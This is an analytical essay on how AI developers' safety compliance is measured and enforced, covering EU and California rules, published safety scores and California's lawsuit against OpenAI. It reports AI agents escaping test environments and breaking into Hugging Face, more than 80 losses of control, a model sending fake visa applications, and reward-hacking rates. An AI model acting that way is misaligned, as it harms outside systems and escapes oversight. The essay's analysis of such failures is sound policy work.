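Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others with weaker safeguards continued, the least careful firms would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

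The argument has some merit, since a pause by one firm does little if its customers move to another. But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first promised to pause, and such a promise is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the firm. Outsiders who had relied on the promise now have to judge for themselves how large Anthropic's lead is.

The revision also committed Anthropic to publishing Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for improving safety, and Risk Reports on its models. The policy became stricter about disclosure and laxer about stopping, so saying that its stringency fell is too simple unless the duty is specified.

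The scaling policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has a separate framework for California's law, which it could also amend without anyone's approval.

### Signing one chapter of three

The EU's Code of Practice limits this freedom because its signatories don't write it alone, but they can decide how much of it to sign. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about 25 names. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen still gave Meta as their example of a frontier company that had declined.

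xAI said that the chapters it left out would harm innovation and that the one on copyright went too far. Meta complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the AI Act requires.

The number of chapters a firm signs doesn't measure how far it complies. By that count, OpenAI would score three out of three, xAI one and Meta zero, but signing is voluntary, so a firm that declines hasn't broken anything. A small company whose models fall below the threshold for the safety chapter has only two chapters that concern it, and would look two-thirds compliant after signing both. A signature shows only how a firm intends to prove compliance. A company could sign all three chapters and ignore half of what they contain, or do everything in them without signing any.

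xAI signed neither the transparency nor the copyright chapter, but the Act still requires it to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on its models, and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it trained on. Meta owes all of this too. If it has a model above the computing threshold on the EU market, it normally owes the safety duties as well.

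Under the text of Article 55 that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission assesses whether a non-signatory's own means of complying with those safety duties are adequate. Its guidelines suggest a comparison with the Code and warn that a non-signatory may face more requests for access to test its models throughout the models' lives. The Commission explains that the AI Office will know less about how such a firm complies and will typically want more detail, including about later modifications to the model.

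A non-signatory might give outside evaluators 12 working days with a new model before release, when the Code recommends at least 20. The firm could argue that its evaluators had unusually deep access and needed less time, and it might be right. A signatory that gave the same 12 days would have to explain why it fell short of a recommendation in a code it had accepted. Both firms may give the AI Office much the same evidence, but the signatory starts with an agreed list of measures, while the non-signatory has to persuade the Commission that its own list is good enough.

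An assessor can therefore use a partial signature to decide what to examine next. For xAI, the assessor should ask for the documentation and the copyright policy, and record both subjects as "not yet known" until somebody has examined them.

### When high compliance means that the rule asks little

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Chayes and Chayes belonged to what others called the managerial school, which held that states keep most of their agreements most of the time. It held that when states fall short, it is usually because the text is unclear or their capacity is limited. Improving compliance would then require help and negotiation much more than punishment.

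George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but thought the school had drawn the wrong lesson from it. They argued that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so they comply without any threat. They measured this by a treaty's depth, meaning how far it changes what states would otherwise have done. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by breaking it, and the stronger the punishment has to be.

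A hypothetical example shows how this distorts the record. A legislature is considering ten safety rules. The first would cost a developer $1 million a year to follow, the second $2 million, and so on up to $10 million. Breaking any one of them carries an expected penalty of $2.5 million. If all ten passed, a firm that cares only about money would follow the two cheapest and break the rest. If lobbyists ensured that only those two passed, compliance would be 100%, and the statistics would omit the other eight.

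The argument applies even more strongly to safety frameworks, which developers mostly write alone. OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework before California's law took effect, so some of what now counts as compliance is what the company was already doing.

Depth isn't quite the same as stringency. A rule that outside groups must get two weeks to test every model is fairly strict, but it has no depth for a firm that already gives them three weeks. The rule would gain depth if competition later tempted the firm to cut testing to one week. Anthropic's dropped promise shows that voluntary practices can lapse, so a law that only required firms to keep up today's good practice might matter a great deal. SB 53 doesn't require this, because a firm can amend its framework.

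Defenders of shallow rules answer that governments can deepen them later, once everyone has joined and is used to reporting. The Montreal Protocol is the best example. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996. Few governments would probably have signed the final version at the start. But the protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, the sort of enforcement that Downs and his colleagues thought deep agreements need.

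California may be at an early point on the same path. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The Decoder reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had earlier denied opposing the law and said that OpenAI only wanted it to fit with other standards. Without amendment, the law will also reach more developers, but without becoming stricter. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

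Lobbying can also push the other way, as it did while legislators were drafting SB 53. A rule that demands more will probably lower the compliance rate at first. If California required developers to report every break-in like the one at Hugging Face, some would miss the deadline or argue about the definition. Compliance might fall from 100% under a rule that requires almost no reporting to 70% under one that requires useful reports, and the percentages alone would make this look like a decline.

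### Two numbers for each firm

An assessor can avoid that mistake by reporting stringency and adherence separately. Take two invented developers, each of which releases four models in a year. Firm A promises outside testers five working days with each model and always delivers them. Firm B promises 20 days and delivers them three times, but rushes its last release and gives the testers only 12. With the Code's recommended 20 days as the yardstick for stringency, the results are:

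| | Days promised | Days given at each release | Stringency | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25% | 100% |
| Firm B | 20 | 20, 20, 20, 12 | 100% | 75% |

Judging on adherence alone would rank A above B, even though B gave its testers 72 days in total and A gave its testers 20. B's shortest testing period was more than twice as long as A's longest.

The two firms also call for different responses. A is already keeping its promise, so enforcement won't help, and a regulator who wants more testing there has to change the rule. B only needs to follow its existing rule.

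Reporting adherence and stringency separately also exposes a firm that lowers its own standard. Suppose B responds to its missed target by cutting the promise to ten days for the following year, then gives testers 12 days at each of its four releases. Its adherence rises from 75% to 100%, although its testers now get 48 days in total instead of 72. The weaker promise shows up as a fall in stringency from 100% to 50%. This works only if the assessor judges each release by the version of the framework in force that day.

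Stringency is harder to quantify. Days of testing are easy to compare, but most commitments aren't quantities, and assessors will disagree about whether a promise to consult outside experts is stricter than one to publish test results. They can still sort promises into rough categories, such as weaker than the Code, about equal to it or stricter. The Commission suggests a comparison of this kind to non-signatories, and SaferAI, a non-profit, already grades the frameworks themselves. Rough categories are better than leaving stringency out, which in effect treats every framework as equally strict.

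Scoring adherence and stringency separately is useful even when people disagree about what the rule was. If the Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework correctly, OpenAI had a fairly strict rule for models like GPT-5.3-Codex and broke it. If OpenAI read it correctly, the company followed its rule, but the rule allowed it to release a model with high cyber risk without the extra safeguards, based on proxy tests for autonomy. An assessor who can't settle the question can publish both results, with OpenAI losing marks for adherence under the first reading and for stringency under the second.

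## What published compliance scores measure and whether they track safety

Researchers and campaign groups have been scoring AI companies since 2023, but none of the main scores separates adherence from stringency in this way. Anthropic gets 80% on one, 34% on another and a C+ on a third. The scorers were counting different things, so these results don't conflict.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

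In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included protecting model weights, paying outsiders who report weaknesses, and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find dangerous flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done.

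The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators, each quoting a phrase from the commitments, and wrote a test for each. For example, to pass the test for the promise to empower trust and safety teams, a company's documents had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. For each indicator, a company got one point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it passed the test, and zero otherwise.

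Company scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI, with a mean of 53.3%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, for which 11 received no points. Their next lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The study gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text but full marks in the tables. If the text is right, Palantir's overall score drops from 47% to 37%.

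The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier development, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. (Correcting Palantir's score would lower the second average by one percentage point.) The Forum probably deserves little credit for this gap. All six members were among the first seven companies to sign, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Downs and colleagues made the same point about states that sign treaties. The rubric also gives a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. All six members got that point, compared with one of the other ten companies, which explains about three of the 34 percentage points.

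The study measured how much adherence a company had documented in public, which depends partly on how much the company discloses. It was meant to measure adherence itself.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, the non-profit that grades frameworks, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored only the text, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a weight and is scored from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

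The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four areas. A framework that combined the companies' best commitments on each criterion would score 54%, so the companies could raise their scores a good deal by copying one another.

The low scores partly reflect vague wording. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. A later version compares the rate only with "historical rates", so an outsider would struggle to show that a model had crossed the threshold. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms that others could check, how much risk they accept.

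This is mainly a stringency score, because it grades what the documents require rather than what the companies do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The omission may well have been a breach, but it doesn't affect a score for the framework's text.

### A panel of seven experts

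The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgement instead of a fixed formula. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered.

Seven experts then gave each company letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much the indicators within a domain mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F nothing. Here are its results next to the other two sets of scores:

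| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the White House study) | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | – | – | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F (0.47) |
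| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |

The index mixes stringency, disclosure and actual practice. One domain covers safety frameworks, graded with indicators that SaferAI developed. Another covers how much a company publishes, and a third includes how its models perform on safety benchmarks. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None got more than a D+, and six failed.

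Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. No law requires either. The index therefore measures what the panel considers responsible conduct, and a company could fail it while obeying every law that applies to it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only disclosure. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the latest edition and xAI scored 14, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers added new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, so it's unclear how much less any one company disclosed.

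Eight companies have both a White House score and a framework score, and the two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). The rankings may agree because careful companies do well on any sensible test, but large companies that publish a lot would also do well on any test that relies on what they publish.

### When a company says nothing

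Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could guard its model weights well, publish nothing about it and score zero. Wang and colleagues accept this, and that describing security measures in full could weaken them, but reply that the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. They add that at least one company had published enough to meet each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably publish more without harm.

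This is a good reason for companies to publish more, but not for treating publishing nothing as failure. A company that had published nothing hadn't refused the researchers any evidence, so "not yet known" would have been more accurate than a score of zero.

The other scorers treated undisclosed information differently. The Future of Life Institute left out the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework. Mistral had promised one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 but hadn't published it, so SaferAI didn't score the company. Cohere ranks last because the framework it published was thin.

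Not answering the survey may also explain part of xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh in the AI Safety Index, since it had answered every earlier one. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

Outside auditors could supply some of the missing evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the White House Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire auditors. This will help scorers only if somebody publishes the auditors' findings.

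Some companies score higher because they get credit for commitments that don't apply to them. The White House commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. If one of these companies were credited with 13 of the 30 indicators, including the four on marking, it would score 43%. It would score 35% (9 of 26) if the researchers had excluded those four.

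### Weights and graders

The White House study weights every indicator equally, so a commitment with seven indicators affects the score more than one with two. Under this weighting, Google scores 77% and Microsoft 73%. If each of the eight commitments has equal weight instead, Microsoft leads Google 74% to 72%.

SaferAI's ranking is just as sensitive. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its much higher score for governance. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%, and G42, an Emirati technology company, would fall from third place to fifth. Readers can do this calculation because SaferAI publishes its weights. They can't do it for the AI Safety Index, because each expert chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

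Graders also disagree about what they read. Two researchers independently scored every company on every White House indicator and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 75.6%, which they call substantial agreement. But these were yes-or-no decisions, and about 53% of the final answers were yes. Two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

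κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The two graders' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, assuming they gave a yes about as often as the team did in the final scores. The whole team then discussed the 117 disagreements, about seven for each company, and settled on a final score for each. Each disputed item was worth 3.3 percentage points, so a different team might have moved a company's score by ten points or more. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments, which seems fair, as nobody has defined what it takes to "protect children".

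At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion first and others reviewed the result. This probably produces more agreement than independent scoring would, because reviewers start from the first researcher's score. But SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that disputes a score can point to the quoted passage.

An outsider can't check the AI Safety Index in this way. The institute says it chose experts with no conflicts of interest. One of the seven reviewers is the founder and president of Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Her role there doesn't show that her grades were unfair, but nobody outside the institute can see whether any one reviewer's grades differed much from the others'. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 it needed to keep its earlier C+, so a few slightly higher grades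 would have preserved it.

### Writing to the rubric

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and later scored that framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI discloses its role, and the framework does contain firm promises, such as an annual external audit. But an organisation that knows its own scoring criteria can help a company meet them.

Any company could do the same without help, since the criteria are public. If a company copied the best passages from its rivals' frameworks, its score could rise to 54% with no change in its conduct. Stelling and colleagues admit that public grading may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. They note that companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because ambitious promises are easier to make under less pressure to carry them out.

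They answer that the criteria cover things companies ought to promise in public, and that legal penalties may keep practice in line with the promises. This is somewhat persuasive in California, where SB 53's penalties would cover promises copied into a large developer's framework. But those penalties discourage the firm promises that SaferAI's score rewards, and a company's lawyers will probably worry more about the law than about the score.

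Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which still included the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026.

### What child-care inspections found

Even a score with perfect evidence and sensible weights might not predict harm. Richard Fiene, who has studied American child-care licensing since the 1970s, tested the link between compliance and results in a field with far more licence holders than AI has developers. Child-care centres must follow many rules, covering things such as staff numbers, training, fences and record-keeping. Fiene compared how many of these rules each centre met with the quality of its care, as rated by trained observers on standard scales. His early samples came from Pennsylvania, and later ones came from other states and from Head Start, the federal programme for young children in low-income families.

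Quality rose as centres went from low compliance to substantial compliance (breaking only a few, generally minor, rules). Between substantial and full compliance, quality levelled off or fell slightly. Fiene concluded that agencies could accept substantial compliance and concentrate on the rules that protect children from serious harm or best predict whether a centre follows the rest.

The result has weaknesses even for child care. A centre that breaks three of 200 rules is still 98.5% compliant, so we shouldn't expect its quality to differ much from that of a fully compliant one. Some perfect records may also come from hurried inspectors who missed violations, which would make full compliance look less useful than it is. And the observers rated everyday care, such as how staff talked to children, so a centre could score well while leaving a fire exit locked.

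### Why rare disasters are different

Child-care centres provide care every day, so an observer can rate its quality in a morning. But most frontier developers will probably get through any given year without a catastrophe, whether or not they comply. Suppose full compliance cuts a firm's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A researcher would need records covering about 2,300 firm-years at each level of compliance to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Collecting those records from eight firms, four at each level, would take nearly 600 years.

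Over ten years, there would be a 45% chance that none of the four less compliant firms had a catastrophe, compared with 67% for the other four. A study of that decade would very probably find no significant difference between the groups. Readers might take this as a replication of Fiene's result, even though full compliance had halved the risk.

The meaning of "substantial" also matters, because Fiene's centres were generally breaking minor rules, whereas an AI developer could meet 97% of its duties and still fail to protect its model weights. His findings therefore give Illinois' auditors reason to be relaxed about a late form, but not about a missing safeguard. His idea of concentrating on the rules that best predict compliance with the rest is also hard to apply to AI, because choosing those rules requires records from many firms.

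### Scores and the incidents of 2026

Taken at face value, all three sets of scores put OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places. Both companies were also behind some of the year's best-known incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model sent fake visa applications to the State Department.

That probably reflects how much the two companies test and monitor their models more than how careless they are, but there are too few companies to be sure. Even with comparable incident counts for all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7, positive or negative, to be unlikely to be due to chance.

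The index collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The RubyGems incident had already happened but was not yet public. The index's grades can therefore serve as a rough prediction. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with various outside testers. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of its own cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had earned the grade by testing its models for dangerous abilities, which is itself dangerous if the models can escape the test environment.

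Although one case proves little, the institute's written advice was a better guide to where OpenAI might fail than the C+ grade. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use, rather than afterwards, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one.

Tests of how models behave are another possible check. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for an OpenAI model, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for an xAI model and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for the first three companies are roughly what their AI Safety Index grades would suggest, but Google DeepMind, which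 got a C, had a higher rate than xAI, which got an F.

Google DeepMind also had the best results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. A single grade for the company can't predict both results. Cheating in a test also isn't the same as harming someone, and the tracker tested newer models than the panel graded in June.

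A more informative test would follow one company over time and compare its score on a single duty with a single outcome. For example, if the score tracks safety, a developer whose score for securing its test environments rose in March should see fewer of its models' escape attempts succeed by the summer. Such attempts are common enough to count, and comparing a company with itself avoids the problem that companies such as OpenAI and Mistral differ in nearly every way. The developer would have to keep testing an old model alongside its new ones, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the test environments had become more secure or the models had changed.

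## What regulators do about partial compliance

Regulators have to act before there is proof that compliance scores predict harm. When a firm meets only part of a duty, an official has to decide whether it broke the law and then what to do about it. In law, the first decision is usually a yes or a no, and the second is a matter of degree. Drivers doing 34 and 70 miles an hour in a 30 zone are both speeding, but only the one doing 70 is likely to lose her licence.

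Under most AI laws, regulators and courts grade partial compliance after finding a violation, when they set the size of a fine, draft a court order or decide to send a letter first.

### One finding and a range of amounts

SB 53's penalty section, which Public.Law reprints, applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a misleading statement that the act forbids, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on "the severity of the violation" and can't exceed $1 million.

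A firm that publishes a release report without one of the required summaries has failed to publish a "compliant" document, and so has a firm that publishes nothing. Both have committed a violation, and the difference between them can affect only the amount of the penalty. The section doesn't define severity, so a court would have to decide for itself which factors to consider, such as how much danger the breach created, how long it lasted or whether the firm meant it.

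The EU's rule for general-purpose models, Article 101 of the AI Act, has the same two stages. The Commission must first find that a provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The fine then depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, with a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The higher figure applies, so the maximum is 3% for any provider with a turnover above €500 million.

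Article 101 also requires the Commission to take account of commitments that a provider made under the Code of Practice, but it doesn't specify how much they count. Reducing the fine for commitments the firm kept seems more sensible than reducing it for a signature alone. If a signatory reports an incident three days late but has followed the rest of the safety chapter, including the interim reports, its record suggests an isolated lapse, and a smaller fine would be reasonable. The signature of a company such as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, should count for little in a copyright case.

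### What counts as one violation

A limit of $1 million per violation doesn't limit the total until somebody decides what one violation is. Imagine a large developer in California that releases three models in a year and later makes a substantial modification to one of them, so that it owes four release reports. It publishes each report 50 days late. The highest possible penalty depends on the unit:

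| What counts as one violation | Number | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failure | 1 | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million |
| Each document | 4 | $4 million |
| Each day that each document is late | 200 | $200 million |

SB 53's penalty section doesn't define what counts as one violation. Counting by document fits the wording best, since the violation is failing to publish "a compliant document". The section doesn't make each day a separate violation, and legislatures that want to count days usually write that into the statute, so a court would probably hesitate to do it here. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into the millions depending on a breach's severity and duration. Under SB 53, though, a long delay may have to be treated as greater severity, within the same $1 million limit.

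It is even less clear what counts as a single violation when the promise is in a framework. The Midas Project's complaint about 12 missing risk tiers across three OpenAI releases could be counted as one violation, three or 12.

Firms can also influence the count. If courts count documents, a developer that doubts its own reports could combine four models in one report and risk one violation instead of four. If courts count models, the developer could present a new model as an update of an old one. A regulator can prevent some of this by announcing beforehand what counts as one violation, but firms would then know exactly what to rearrange.

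A bill in the US Senate would base penalties on how long a violation lasts. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The late developer above could owe up to $50 million for its 200 days. At the maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation could reach California's limit on the fourth day.

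Daily penalties also give a late firm more reason to catch up. If the penalty is per document, a developer that is already 50 days late saves little by publishing on day 51 instead of day 90, unless the court treats the extra delay as more severe. Under the Senate bill, each additional day could cost it another $250,000 per report. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the bill by early October. A House discussion draft would instead stop states from regulating AI development for three years.

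### Europe's first information requests

In August 2026, Europe's AI Office began using its new powers by sending formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one of which concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor models already on the market. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but some of them develop the world's most advanced models.

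The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal compliance dialogues. These companies had to explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules and supply the missing summaries. A company that hadn't published a summary but was discussing it with the AI Office was therefore left out of this round, so the office graded its response to the same missed duty by whether a company was cooperating.

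Published accounts differ on when the AI Office sent the requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, Mondaq gives 29 August and Mills gives 1 September. 24 August is the most likely date, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and because it was a Monday, whereas 29 August was a Saturday. The later dates may reflect when the news became public.

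The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Mondaq explains that, for AI systems the AI Office supervises, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. But for general-purpose models, Mondaq warns that a provider risks a fine under Article 101 if it ignores a request or answers it incompletely.

The maximum fine for an incomplete answer is the same as for breaking the safety duties. A lower maximum would give firms a financial reason to conceal breaches. Suppose a complete answer would reveal a breach that carries a €100 million fine, and the maximum fine for leaving it out were €10 million. A firm that cared only about money would leave it out, even if it was certain to pay the smaller fine, provided the breach stayed hidden.

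If the answers don't satisfy the AI Office, it can test the model and use stronger powers, such as having the model withdrawn. By early December 2026, no fine or finding of a breach had become public. Mätzler, writing on 2 December, still treated the requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. He described the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

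The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers (businesses that build on another company's model), so it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it. A downstream provider that never received the technical documentation it was owed can complain, and a well-supported complaint can give the office grounds for an inquiry. These channels should work better for breaches with an identifiable victim than for breaches such as weak protection of model weights, which a customer would rarely notice.

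### California's case against OpenAI

American states also began with a letter after the Hugging Face attack, but theirs was stern. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August and sent by a coalition of attorneys general, accused OpenAI of being unable or unwilling to make its products safe. According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the coalition demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the attack until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. Within three weeks Alabama had opened its own investigation and issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

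California announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

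The state claims in its suit that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about its safety and letting its agents into other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Harm and social value are matters of degree, and a court would have to weigh them before ruling yes or no on whether there is a nuisance.

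California Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports of lost control, and IBTimes UK notes that they aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They could include cases where an agent escaped a test environment and did nothing else.

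The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. So even by the state's account, OpenAI partly complied. An outsider would need to compare the state's questions with OpenAI's answers to judge how fully, because a few dozen messages might be most of what the state asked for or a tiny fraction of it.

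OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI could have published a great deal and still failed to answer specific questions, so its reply doesn't refute the charge about the subpoenas.

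The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also reached systems they shouldn't have. But a regulator with limited staff can defensibly start with the most serious known incident. In contrast, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four advocacy groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The groups want only an injunction, and they argue in the opening pages that the companies "must be stopped" because nobody has a reliable way to control their systems. If they are right, differences in how well the five companies comply hardly matter.

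The heading of California's complaint does not mention SB 53, but the state may still rely on that law, because a plaintiff can use the ban on unlawful practices to bring claims over breaches of other statutes. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. This resembles one of SB 53's four violations, but the state uses it there to support the claim that the company's assurances were misleading. It is too early to treat the case as a test of SB 53 or as a decision not to use it.

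The same counting problem arises under the older law. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each person who read a misleading statement about safety, a million readers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. There is precedent for a very large count. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California trial court counted about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 each, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million of the penalty.

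The Unfair Competition Law gives judges more guidance on the size of a penalty than SB 53 does. The factors it lists include the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, their persistence and duration, whether the defendant acted wilfully, and the defendant's wealth. A judge could therefore count a very large number of violations and set a low penalty for each.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and that the suit would force the company to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These requirements may matter more than the money. A judge can tailor them to the failure, for example by letting OpenAI continue most of its testing but requiring isolated networks and constant human monitoring for tests of hacking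 ability.

### Starting with persuasion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out a theory of this kind of escalation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because regulators should use it most. The levels above it are, in ascending order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator starts low, moves up if the firm doesn't respond, and moves back down once it does.

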